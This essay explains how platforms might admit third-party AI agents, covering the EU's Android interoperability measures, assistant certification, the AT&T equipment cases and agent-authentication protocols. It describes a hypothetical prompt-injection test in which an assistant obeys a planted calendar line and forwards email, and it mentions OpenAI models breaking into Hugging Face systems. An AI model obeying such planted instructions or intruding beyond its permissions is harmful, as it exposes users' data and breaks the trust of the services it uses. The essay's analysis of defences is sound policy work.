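Open access could still leave customers dependent on a few assistants. Marro and Torr concede that a popular agent could gain bargaining power over the services it uses, and that its maker could favour commercial partners. Bostoen and Krämer call this foreclosure by an AI agent. If most of a grocer's customers used the same assistant, its developer could demand a fee and send orders to another shop if the grocer refused. A right to connect would not prevent this. Customers would need to be able to take their data and switch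 to another assistant, which is why the W3C draft lists switching as one of a user agent's duties.

### Google's plan to let websites check visitors' software

In 2023, engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website ask for proof of the software and device a visitor was using. They wanted to help websites detect bots, fake engagement and cheating in games without tracking people. The proposal worked as follows:

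1. The website asked the browser for a token and supplied a value that tied the token to that particular request.
2. The browser passed the request to an attester, a third party that could judge whether the device and its software were genuine. On an Android phone, this could be Google Play.
3. The attester signed a verdict and returned it.
4. The website checked the signature and decided whether it trusted that attester and verdict.

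Critics, including Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers, feared that websites would turn away anyone without an approved token. Websites might reject a harmless new browser or unusual operating system because no major attester recognised it. The attesters would probably be the companies that already controlled the main operating systems, so Google could have been judging its own browser's competitors.

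Google's engineers had anticipated part of this problem and considered having browsers withhold the token from a small share of requests, so that websites could not demand one from everybody without losing legitimate visitors. Critics doubted that this safeguard would last once websites came to rely on the tokens. In November 2023, Google said the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal, citing feedback. Google then moved to a narrower system for web content embedded in Android apps.

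The original proposal might not have kept AI agents out anyway. The token would have attested to the device and its software, so an assistant using an approved browser on a genuine phone could still have passed.

### How AT&T lost its veto over telephone equipment

AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the US telephone network, once imposed a similar restriction. Its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), prohibited customers from attaching any device AT&T had not supplied, and AT&T claimed the right to cut off their service if they did.

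The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the conversation. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. The manufacturer complained to the FCC in 1948. The telephone companies claimed that the cup would lead people to leave telephones off the hook more often, which the FCC called largely conjectural. The FCC found no physical harm to the network, but found that the cup could muffle the speaker's voice by up to 13 decibels. In 1955, it ruled for the telephone companies.

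The D.C. Circuit's *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956) overturned that ruling. The judges reasoned that the muffled sound affected only the two people on the call. The telephone companies also did not object to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which could distort the voice more. The court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, the judges added that it seemed inherently unfair that AT&T could sell its own equipment until the regulator stopped it, while a competitor needed permission first.

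AT&T changed the tariff but still prohibited devices that connected its network to other systems. One of these was the Carterfone, a cradle for a telephone handset that linked the call to a two-way radio. *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*, from History of Computer Communications, recounts that the device let people on oil rigs, for example, speak to their families. AT&T argued that it needed absolute control because it was responsible for the whole network. It also claimed that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Temin writes that Strassburg, an FCC official, demanded that AT&T explain exactly what damage the device would do to the network, beyond any inconvenience to its users.

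The FCC's hearing examiner found that the Carterfone had no material adverse effect on the telephone system. He would have allowed it but kept the general ban, because he feared that other devices could cause serious harm. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the ban because it prohibited harmless devices along with harmful ones. The ban was also discriminatory, since AT&T approved its own connecting equipment. AT&T could still refuse devices that caused actual harm, and could propose reasonable technical standards.

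AT&T took advantage of this with a new tariff that allowed outside equipment only through a connecting unit that the telephone company supplied. The company also had to supply the part that dialled. The FCC let these terms take effect, then began to study whether they were technically necessary.

A registration programme introduced in 1975 and 1976 replaced them. As the Fourth Circuit explained in *North Carolina Utilities Commission et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), manufacturers registered each model as meeting a technical specification, and customers could then plug it in directly. The telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same requirements. Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court and lost.

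The specification protected against four harms: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, faults in its billing machinery, and worse service for people who were not on the call. It set no standard for a telephone's quality except where poor quality harmed the network, so customers could buy one that sounded bad. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) credits the programme with lower prices and a much wider range of equipment, including computer modems. That is the regulator's account of its own programme, and other changes, such as the growth of private testing laboratories, also helped.

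Delays continued after the standard was written. The FCC had to grant waivers for new technologies, including fast internet connections over telephone lines, because its rules lagged behind them. In 2001 it handed most of the work of setting standards and approving equipment to private bodies, but the FCC's *Common carrier services* kept the regulator as the last resort for disputes.

### Where AI agents differ from telephones

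An AI assistant is harder to test than a telephone. A laboratory can measure the voltage that a telephone puts on a line, and other units of the same model should behave in much the same way. An assistant's behaviour depends on its instructions, the pages it reads and the underlying model, all of which can change. Text hidden in a product description might redirect a customer's assistant, whereas a stranger could not take over her telephone by talking to it.

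Some of the four harms have close equivalents for AI agents. A shop could require shopping assistants not to overload its website, interfere with payments or degrade the service for other customers, and let users judge the quality of the assistants' advice. It would be harder to write a test for an agent that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. The Hush-A-Phone court would surely still have called that publicly detrimental.

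AT&T also had near-total control of the network, and US law required its terms to be reasonable and free of unjust discrimination. A grocer generally has no such duty, and its customers can shop elsewhere. The comparison with AT&T is closer for Google and Apple, which control almost all phone operating systems in Europe and offer their own assistants.

Even AT&T's customers never gained an unconditional right to connect their own equipment. The company had to let them connect registered models directly, but unregistered equipment still had to go through a protective unit.

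## The case for admission by certificate, and the EU's Android decision

The telephone registration programme took away AT&T's veto without giving every device a right to connect, and some people want a similar arrangement for AI agents. On this view, a platform should publish its conditions in advance and admit any agent that meets them. The conditions have to be specific enough to test, and the platform's own agent has to meet them too.

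The agent would still carry the burden of proof, as supporters of exclusion want. But the platform couldn't add a new condition just as a competitor was about to meet the old ones, or reject an agent because of who made it. Applying the conditions to its own agent would also give the platform a reason to leave out needless ones. If a phone maker required assistants to ask for confirmation before every tap, its own assistant would become as tedious to use as its competitors'.

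This protection is weaker if the phone maker bases the conditions on what its own assistant already does, because an assistant that works differently could be just as safe and still fail them.

*The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea, 2026) proposes tiers of access. Any app could have ordinary access, but deep access to the operating system would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Diana Năsulea works at an institute that promotes classical liberal ideas and opposes heavy regulation herself. Bologa adds that companies must be able to challenge the conditions.

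On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Google to open parts of Android to competing assistants, putting a version of this position into law.

### Article 6(7) and the integrity exception

The Commission acted under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to gatekeepers that control an operating system. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* lists these as Google for Android, Apple for the iPhone and iPad, and Microsoft for Windows. Each must let other companies use hardware and software features free of charge, with access equivalent to what its own services have.

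Competitors can therefore claim only the access that the gatekeeper gives its own services. If Google's assistant, Gemini, can operate other apps, competing assistants have a claim to do the same, but they have no such claim to a feature that Google withholds from all its own services.

A competitor does not first have to prove that Google has harmed competition. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) contrasts this with ordinary antitrust cases, which can take a decade to produce a remedy.

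The integrity exception in the same article allows a gatekeeper to take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, or hardware and software features. The gatekeeper has to justify these measures. If one assistant leaked passwords, Google would struggle to justify cutting off every assistant, because suspending the faulty one would solve the problem with less damage to competition.

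The scope of "integrity" is harder to settle. An assistant that corrupts the operating system clearly compromises its integrity, but one that forwards the user's emails to a stranger may leave the operating system undamaged. Even then, as Bologa points out, Article 8(1) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to comply with privacy and cybersecurity law, and the assistant's developer has its own duties under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR.

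The Commission used a procedure called specification, in which it spells out what a gatekeeper has to do to comply. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the resulting measures are legally binding but involve no finding of a breach and no fine. If Google ignored the measures, the Commission could open a separate case and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

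During the proceedings, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Opening Pandora's Interface* asked how much security risk is too much for the sake of interoperability. The Commission divided the features into those that any app may use and those for which Google may require a certificate, but did not set an acceptable level of risk.

### The 11 features

*Alphabet specification proceedings*, a European Commission Q&A page about Google's parent company, describes 11 features. Six are open to any app, and five may require certification.

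| Feature | What it offers a competing assistant | May Google require a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation handle | The user can summon the assistant with a long press | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | A spoken phrase wakes the assistant, even when the display is off | No |
| Ambient data | A live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| System-level on-device models | Use of Google's AI models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
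| On-device model implementation | The developer can install and run its own model on the phone | No |
| Background execution | The assistant can keep working while the user does something else | No |
| Centralised access to app data | One place to search the data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Unprompted suggestions that draw on the user's location, screen and other context | Yes |
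| Structured on-device integration | Tasks that other apps offer to assistants, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | The assistant can operate other apps by imitating the user | Yes |
| System integration | Control of settings such as Bluetooth and display brightness | Yes |

Some commentators count 12 features because they list integration with Google's own services separately. The Commission includes access to Gmail, Calendar and six other Google apps under structured integration. The user can decide which assistants may have each feature.

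Screen automation would help the grocery customer if her grocer's app had no functions designed for assistants. In Android's system, called Computer Control, the assistant works in a separate virtual window while she uses her phone for something else. In the Commission's example, it opens her shopping list app, reads the list, then opens the supermarket's app and orders each item. Because the assistant imitates the user, it can do things in an app that the developer never intended software to do.

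Structured integration gives the developer more control. An email company might let assistants draft messages but not delete them, and an assistant would see only the tasks the company offers.

An assistant can use ambient data to recognise a sound, identify an object in front of the camera or guide someone through what is on the screen. That data could also include a private conversation or somebody else's message. Competing assistants get the data under the same conditions of user consent and awareness as Google's services.

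The division between the two groups is odd in places. Google may require a certificate before an assistant dims the display, but not before it takes a live feed from the microphone. The European Commission justifies the restrictions by the "sensitive nature" of the five features, but a microphone feed seems at least as sensitive. According to Bologa, the Commission refused Google's request to restrict ambient data because competitors need only the access that Google's own services have, though Google can ask again. Gemini has screen automation too, so equal access does not explain why Google may restrict that feature but not ambient data.

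### How the certification scheme works

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an article on the publisher's competition law blog, goes through the Commission's measures by paragraph. Together with the Commission's dates, they produce the following sequence:

1. Google publishes draft terms by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment, and final terms by 1 May.
2. From 1 May, a developer can apply for certification to Google or to an outside certifier, which the measures call a trusted certification authority.
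3. The assessor checks the assistant against the eligibility conditions in paragraph 125 and has to finish within four weeks of receiving the application.
4. If it passes, it becomes a "Qualified AI assistant" and can use the five restricted features, with the user's consent.
5. Google can temporarily suspend it under paragraph 131 if a "consistent body of evidence" shows practices that could cause immediate harm to users.
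6. The developer can appeal under paragraph 134 to a body that Google appoints.

Google must make the features available in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19 or 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Services other than AI assistants can also seek access to the restricted features through a separate process.

Paragraph 125 requires Google's criteria to be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. The conditions require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret the user's intent and act on it, and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", such as malicious instructions in a webpage or email. They also require its developer to keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant resists attack. The measures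 also address data minimisation, meaning that an assistant should collect no more personal data than it needs.

Bologa reports that Google's own services have to meet the same conditions. Google can't add commercial requirements or reserve access for the user's default assistant. It also has to provide documentation and let developers test the features before release. The duties also cover Android phones from other manufacturers.

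A user can opt out of certification for a particular assistant on her own phone, giving it access to the restricted features without a certificate. People who build their own assistants, or trust a small developer, can therefore give those assistants access without depending on Google.

As written, this comes close to the middle position, because Google has to publish the conditions and apply them to itself. It is less certain whether anyone can test them, since there is not yet a test for "adequately hardened". Google has until February to propose one.

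### Google's objections and its appeal

Google welcomed the chance to certify assistants for the five restricted features but objected to much of the rest. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, set out its case on 5 August. (Kleidermacher is Google's vice president of engineering for Android security and privacy, and Liderman is a director in the same area.)

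They object most strongly to opening ambient data to any app. They argue that makers of malicious software want exactly this kind of continuous, hidden access to microphones and screens. "Hidden" overstates what the Commission ordered, because a competing assistant has to meet the same conditions of user awareness as Google's own services. If Google's services show an indicator while they listen, Google can require competitors to show one too. But a user who knows that an assistant is listening may still not know where the recording goes, and nobody has to check that before the assistant gets access.

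The user's opt-out also worries Kleidermacher and Liderman. A scammer who has persuaded someone to install an app could talk that person through switching off the certificate requirement, which would let the app operate the person's other apps. They call such loopholes "a gift to scammers". They also quote Ashwini Rao, head of the company Eydle, who warns that people grow tired of consent requests, especially when an assistant carries out one step after another. Rao would vary the requirements with the depth of access, the data involved and the type of action.

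This objection is serious because the opt-out gives the least protection to the people who are easiest to deceive. But the figures that Kleidermacher and Liderman cite do not show how large the danger is. They put scam losses at roughly 1% of global GDP, then cite $442 billion, which is closer to 0.4%. They also cite surveys of scam calls and texts. None of these figures concerns AI assistants with deep access to a phone, and many of the scams need no access to the phone's software.

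Google and its critics describe the scheme for outside certifiers differently. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that an assistant could get the restricted features through a third party "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". Wolters Kluwer, however, reads the measures as letting Google approve the certifiers and revoke certificates. The two accounts are compatible if Google can choose certifiers but cannot review each approval before it takes effect. Google wants that review, and control over suspension and revocation, which would give it the final decision on each competitor's access. It argues that it has better information about threats and is directly accountable to users.

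Kleidermacher and Liderman are on firmer ground when they say that the standards are immature. ETSI, a European standards body, published its baseline security standard for AI in December 2025, and they note that it does not yet deal with the particular risks of agents. The certifiers will therefore have to judge an agent's resistance to hidden instructions without an established test. (How much such tests can prove is a separate question.)

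They also see a conflict with other EU law. DEKRA, a testing and certification company, argues that the DMA opens powerful functions to outside agents, while the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to minimize a device's exposure to attack. The Commission replies that the Cyber Resilience Act continues to apply. Google must therefore satisfy both laws, but the Commission's reply does not explain how to do so when opening a feature gives attackers a new way in.

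Twelve outside experts signed the post in support of consulting cybersecurity specialists, a narrower position than Google's full list of objections. Several work for companies that test or certify products and could gain business from a stricter scheme.

Google then appealed to the EU's General Court against both July orders, the one on Android and another requiring it to share search data. The appeal became public on 29 September, the date of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports Google's grounds as weaker privacy safeguards and security risks to European users. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, reports Google's concern that competitors could see people's personal searches without sufficient anonymisation. That concern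 relates to the search order and has no direct bearing on whether an assistant may operate apps.

A Commission decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google asked the court to suspend the search-data order. On 4 December, Bologa still gave 1 February 2027 as the date for the draft Android terms, so developers were waiting to learn what conditions they would have to meet.

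Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), from a technology blog hostile to the decision, suggests that Google might also respond by removing Gemini's deep access in the EU to avoid building the same access for competitors. All assistants would then be treated equally, but none would have deep access. The post leaves open whether the measures would permit this, and says it is more likely that Google will build the access and no major developer will use it. Similarly, the DMA led Apple to build the tools needed to support outside browser engines on the iPhone, but nobody has released such an engine.

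The certification scheme contradicts another claim by Daring Fireball, that Google is not allowed to apply any checks to competing assistants. Google can set rules even for background execution, which any app may use, as long as the rules are transparent, objective and the same for its own apps.

### The complaint that Google keeps the gate

*Keeping the Gate* makes the opposite criticism, that the five restricted features cover most of what an assistant needs to understand the user's situation and act on it. A competitor can't match Gemini at these most important tasks until it has a certificate, and Google sets the terms for getting one.

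The article's main objection is that the conditions are too vague for the Commission to enforce. A regulator can check whether an app has a particular permission, or whether a software interface returns what its documentation specifies, but it has no comparable way to check whether an assistant has "advanced reasoning capabilities". Someone has to judge that, and they will often work for Google or for a certifier that Google approved.

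The power to suspend assistants has the same weakness. The measures require a consistent body of evidence but set no standard for how strong it must be. Wolters Kluwer compares the power with Play Protect, Google's system for disabling harmful Android apps, which has a record of false alarms. A mistaken suspension could cut off a competitor's most useful functions while Gemini kept working.

Outsiders will also find it harder to follow what Google is doing. The Commission's April draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports. The final measures automatically require a publishable version of only the final report on each feature, and of the other reports if the Commission asks. The Commission will monitor Google closely for two years, but it will have less help from competitors, who are usually the first to notice when something does not work.

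In several places, the draft would also have required Google to provide an API, a documented interface that other programs can call. The final measures more often describe the result Google has to achieve, which gives it room to choose a safer or simpler design. But a developer can test a documented interface directly, while proving that a competing assistant works as well as Gemini requires comparing the two in use.

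Google's complaint and this one can both be valid. An honest developer may spend months waiting for Google's terms and then its decision, while a scammer skips certification and talks a victim through the opt-out.

### What the Commission told Apple

The scheme is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier decision, in March 2025, on how Apple had to open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones. As *Keeping the Gate* recounts, the Commission held that Article 6(7) doesn't limit which eligible companies or products may benefit, and that a gatekeeper can't be left to decide which ones do. Examining each company individually would bring back the case-by-case investigation that lawmakers had rejected.

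The Commission said Apple could not justify a restriction merely by claiming that other companies could not be trusted because they were not Apple. It called trust "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control", which nobody else could verify. It also concluded that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access, but had chosen integrity as the only ground.

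Sixteen months later, the EU allowed Google to examine each assistant against standards of privacy, security and integrity. Some of the conditions concern the developer's reliability, which is close to a test of whether Google can trust the developer. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that third parties "simply do not have the same incentives" to protect users' devices, an argument that Apple had made unsuccessfully.

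The Wolters Kluwer article considers two explanations. The Commission may believe that Google can screen assistants without adding friction, which the article finds unlikely, or that AI agents carry a different kind of risk from headphones. The second explanation is easier to defend, because a fixed technical specification covers more of what can go wrong with headphones or telephones than with an assistant. Even so, a difference in risk better justifies checking the assistant's behaviour than checking its developer's reputation.

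Outside certifiers partly address the concern about verification in the Apple decision, because a second body can repeat Google's assessment. They address it less well if they need Google's approval.

The Android measures do not bind Apple. In its response to the April draft, Apple called any later attempt to apply them to the iPhone "fundamentally incompatible" with its approach to product design. But Article 6(7) covers Apple's operating systems too, so the Commission could open similar proceedings. It would have to decide whether an iPhone assistant is more like headphones or an Android assistant.

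### An assistant that obeys a malicious invitation

Bologa proposes that certifiers test an assistant by asking it to rearrange a meeting and giving it a malicious invitation. The following example uses an invented assistant and invented numbers to show how the scheme might handle a failure. Google has not yet published its tests.

A small developer applies to Google for access to screen automation on 3 May 2027. A tester asks the developer's assistant to move a Thursday meeting. The calendar invitation includes a line telling assistants to open the email app and forward the latest message to an outside address. The assistant follows that instruction in three of 100 attempts.

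Google has until 31 May to decide whether this counts as a failure, and the phrase "adequately hardened" doesn't set a numerical limit. Google's own assistant, Gemini, has to take the same test. If Gemini obeys four times in 100, Google can't set the limit at two without failing Gemini. If Gemini obeys only once, a limit of two admits Gemini and excludes the competitor. It would then be hard to tell whether Google chose the limit for safety or because it fell between the two products' results.

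Suppose Google sets the limit at two and refuses the application. The developer can repair the assistant and reapply. If it does so on 1 July, it should have an answer by 29 July, just before Google's deadline for opening the features. Google will have to settle in its terms whether the developer can repeat only the failed test and how much it may learn about the attack. The exact wording of the attack would help the developer find the fault, but would also let it train the assistant to pass that one test. Bologa wants the results to show which safeguards failed, with the sensitive details available to independent certifiers and the Commission.

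The developer might also take the assistant to an outside certifier. The Commission's questions and answers do not cover what happens after Google has refused. Developers will look for the most lenient certifier if a second application is possible, but without one, outside certifiers will be of little use to a developer that Google has treated unfairly. The terms will also have to settle who pays for certification. Access to the features is free, but an outside certifier has costs, and a high fee would keep out small developers.

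An appeal goes to the body that Google appoints. Whether it is worth making will depend on how independent that body is, how quickly it has to decide and whether it can order Google to admit the assistant. The developer could complain to the Commission instead, but the DMA does not require the Commission to pursue a complaint.

Meanwhile the developer can release the assistant with the six open features, which let it listen for its wake word, see the screen and work in the background. If the user opens the malicious invitation, the assistant may read the instruction from the screen. Without the certificate, it can't use screen automation to tap through her email app, but it still has the fault and might send the attacker something it has already seen or heard.

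The customer can also opt out of certification and give the assistant screen automation anyway. Google could warn her that the assistant failed a security test. But the measures prohibit "unnecessarily cumbersome settings" and extra friction, so Google and the developer may disagree about how alarming the warning can be. Someone on the phone with a scammer may ignore a mild warning, but a severe one could scare people away from assistants that have nothing wrong with them and whose developers never applied for a certificate.

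Suppose the repaired assistant passes in July, and in September a researcher finds new wording that it obeys one time in five. Google can suspend an assistant that "has been engaging in practices" that could cause immediate harm. That description fits a developer that steals data, but it less clearly fits an honest developer whose assistant an attacker has tricked. The power also applies to Qualified AI assistants, so it is unclear whether Google could use it against an assistant that has screen automation only because the user opted out.

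The email company also has an interest, since the assistant would be operating its app. With structured integration, it can choose not to offer a "forward message" task. Daring Fireball reads the measures as stopping an app from offering its data only to Gemini, so the company would probably have to withhold the task from every assistant. For screen automation, the Commission mentions the user's consent but not the app developer's. To keep this assistant out, the company would first have to recognise it, and the assistant works by imitating the phone's owner.

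## Can a platform tell which agent is calling?

An email company or online grocer that wants to keep out a faulty assistant first has to recognise it. The grocer's server receives only a request for a page. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains that a website's operator usually can't tell whether one person will read the reply or a program will feed it into a larger system. Websites have long used a few clues to guess, but agents make all of them less reliable.

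A site can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, but the file doesn't show who is visiting.

A visiting program also sends a user-agent name, a line of text describing itself, which any other program can copy. Even an honest agent may use another program's name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs on Chromium, the software underneath Chrome, and presents itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

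Network addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud servers whose addresses pass from one tenant to another. A developer could buy its own addresses, but this is slow and expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from their previous owner. People also share addresses, for example through a VPN, which routes many customers' traffic through the same servers. In Cloudflare's example, a site that allows each visitor 10 requests a second might allow a shared address 100, based on a guess about how many people use it.

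An assistant in the customer's own browser passes all of these checks because it uses her IP address, her browser's real name and her login. The site can still give it a CAPTCHA, but Mozilla (2026) says that bots now solve these faster and more reliably than people do. Mozilla adds that browsers' privacy protections hide many of the details that sites once used to tell visitors apart, so the people who protect their privacy best are most often mistaken for bots.

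### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for agents that want websites to recognise them. Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, describe a system in which the agent attaches a digital signature to its requests:

1. The company behind the assistant creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key will verify.
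2. The company publishes the public key in a directory, usually a file at a fixed location on its own website. The site's encrypted connection shows that the key came from that domain.
3. The assistant signs parts of its request. These must include the shop's domain and a pointer to the key directory. The assistant can also sign the page it wants and the method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form.
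4. The signature also covers the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and the label "web-bot-auth".
5. The shop follows the pointer and fetches the directory, unless it already has a copy. It then finds the key with the matching fingerprint.
6. The shop uses that key to check the signature against the request it received. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.

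Here is a simplified request from the grocery customer's assistant, with invented names and values:

```
GET /orders/last-week
Host: grocer.example
Signature-Agent: assistant.example
Signature-Input: signed parts = method, host, path, Signature-Agent
                 created = 10:00:00    expires = 10:01:00
                 key = 7Qx4...         tag = web-bot-auth
Signature: kP3vT9...
```

An impostor might get a copy of the assistant's request, perhaps from a leaked server log, though encryption should protect the request while it travels. What the impostor can do with the copy depends on which parts of the request the assistant signed.

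| What the impostor tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sends an exact copy to the grocer before 10:01 | The signature passes, unless the grocer checks for repeats |
| Sends the copy after 10:01 | The signature has expired |
| Changes the page to the checkout | The check fails, but would have passed if the assistant had signed only the domain and the pointer |
| Sends the copy to another shop | The check fails because the domain is different |
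| Names the assistant's directory but signs with another key | The directory doesn't list that key, so the grocer can't attribute the request to the assistant |

The first row describes a replay attack. An assistant can guard against it by including a nonce, a random value used only once, if the shop remembers the values it has already seen. Web Bot Auth leaves this optional. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces.

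The signature also covers the body of the request, which would normally contain the details of an order, only if the assistant adds a digest of the body. Without the digest, someone who intercepted an order for two cartons of oat milk could change it to 200 and the signature would still be valid. Meunier and Major left the digest optional because most automated requests only read pages and have no body to protect.

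A shop has to remember which key belongs to which directory. If it looked up keys by fingerprint alone, an impostor could first get the shop to store its key, then sign with that key while naming the assistant's directory. The shop would recognise the key and wrongly blame the assistant's developer. The developer couldn't fix this by changing its own keys, since the shop would never look at its directory.

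The directory's address serves as the agent's identity, so shops can still recognize the agent after the company replaces its keys. But the protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The company can only delete it from the directory, and shops will keep accepting it until they refresh their copies. The sample directory in the draft lets shops keep a copy for a day, so a thief could impersonate the agent for up to a day after the deletion.

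If the directory is offline and the shop has no copy of the key, the shop should treat the request as unverified, not as forged. A missing signature also doesn't show that the visitor is a bot or is hiding something. People's browsers don't normally sign requests this way, so a shop that turned away every unsigned visitor would lose almost all its human customers.

### Who signs today

Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group that October. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. The IETF listed the draft as a working document that week, so the details may change.

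Companies started using it long before then. According to Rijo, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls this experimental. It still tells websites to rely mainly on network addresses and to treat signatures as additional evidence.

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, classifies Meta's Muse and the personal agent Instinct as well-meaning agents that do not identify themselves. Amazon has made a similar complaint about Muse.

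### Proof that the customer sent the agent

The grocer can't learn anything about the customer from the signature of the assistant's developer. If a million people use the assistant, all their requests may carry the same signature. The grocer needs proof of delegation, meaning proof that this customer authorised this agent to do this task.

South and colleagues describe one way to provide it in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons that let people log in to one site with an account from another. Their design uses three digital tokens:

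- A user token from the customer's login provider establishes who she is.
- An agent token identifies the assistant and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- A delegation token links the other two, and states what she has authorised the assistant to do and for how long.

In the grocery case, the delegation token might allow the assistant to spend up to £80 on food before Friday. The grocer would check that all three tokens are genuine and belong together, then refuse an order for £95. If the customer later disputed an order the assistant had placed, both sides would have a record of what she had allowed.

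People don't usually give instructions in that form. The customer is more likely to ask for "the usual, but nothing too expensive", which the grocer cannot enforce. South and colleagues suggest translating such instructions into precise permissions that people can inspect. The translation could still be wrong, and a customer who approves permissions without reading them carefully might authorise more than she intended.

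Web Bot Auth doesn't include any of this. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent uses a browser on a remote computer. Her agent signs the request, then the browser adds its own signature, which covers the agent's signature. The website can tell that the browser forwarded a request signed by her agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

### Acting against one account behind a shared agent

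Cloudflare discussed the delegation problem on 5 November 2026 in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*. The post concentrates on agents that run on somebody else's computers, such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Its central principle, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, is that putting an agent between a customer and a website shouldn't change their business relationship or either side's security responsibilities. The website should still be able to recognise the customer and hold her accountable, and do the same with the agent and its operator.

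Websites could once block VPNs and similar services and ask people to switch them off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working when most traffic comes through agents, but gives no date. It has announced a coalition on trusted delegation to take proposals to standards bodies, but had not named the members when Rijo wrote.

For now, Cloudflare offers a narrower tool called a Hashed User ID. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from data and that is difficult to turn back into the original. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes the IDs as a way for security teams to investigate and block account abuse. Cloudflare generates them in its own network, which sits between the visitor and the website.

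Suppose 10,000 of the grocer's customers use the same assistant, and one of them is testing stolen card numbers. Blocking the assistant would turn away the other 9,999 too. Cloudflare admits in a post on anonymous credentials that its own defences often respond to an attack by blocking everything from the same source. With Hashed User IDs, the grocer can block the one account and keep serving the rest.

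This depends on the grocer having accounts to tell apart. It won't help with an assistant that reads prices without logging in, and the card tester can come back with a new account if accounts are easy to open. The customer isn't anonymous either, because the grocer can only use her ID to block her if it stays the same between visits.

Fortune (2026) reports on another Cloudflare service, from August, that gives a user a permanent web address as an identity. The user can assign it to several agents so that a shop's software can identify whom they represent. The user can also choose a pseudonym, but two shops that see the same address could still work out that they have the same customer.

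### PACT and proof without a name

Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) on 22 June 2026 with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. PACT is designed around what a website can do without knowing who is visiting. In *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, Constantin (2026) describes the tokens as proof that a visitor is a human or an authorised bot.

According to Mozilla's technical account, many of the harms from bots come from volume, such as sending thousands of spam comments or trying millions of stolen passwords. A website can reduce these harms without knowing whether a visitor is human, as long as it knows the visitor is staying under a limit. The limit has to be tied to something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or a long-standing account. Otherwise, an attacker could get around it by creating new identities.

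For a customer who subscribes to a VPN, the system would work like this:

1. The VPN company acts as an "Anchor". It gives her browser a small batch of tokens called Endorsements.
2. When she visits the grocer, her browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential. The party that grants it is called a "Moderator", which can be the grocer itself or a service that many sites share. Each Moderator chooses which Anchors to trust.
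3. Her browser presents the Credential as she uses the site. The Credential contains a hidden counter, and the Moderator can check that the counter is above a certain level without seeing its exact value.
4. The Moderator raises or lowers the counter according to how she behaves. It can cut her off by refusing to return an updated Credential.

The Moderator learns that one of its trusted Anchors vouched for the grocery customer, but not which one, because that would reveal where she had an account or subscription. No one can use the tokens to link her separate visits, but Cloudflare cautions that addresses, cookies, logins and timing can still identify her. PACT would protect her mainly while she browses, because she has to log in to order.

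A user's assistant could carry her Credentials, which would give it no more access than she has and leave her accountable for what it does. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* suggests that sites that already know a customer from her login or purchases could issue tokens. Or the assistant's developer could become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents, and each Moderator would then decide whether to trust that developer.

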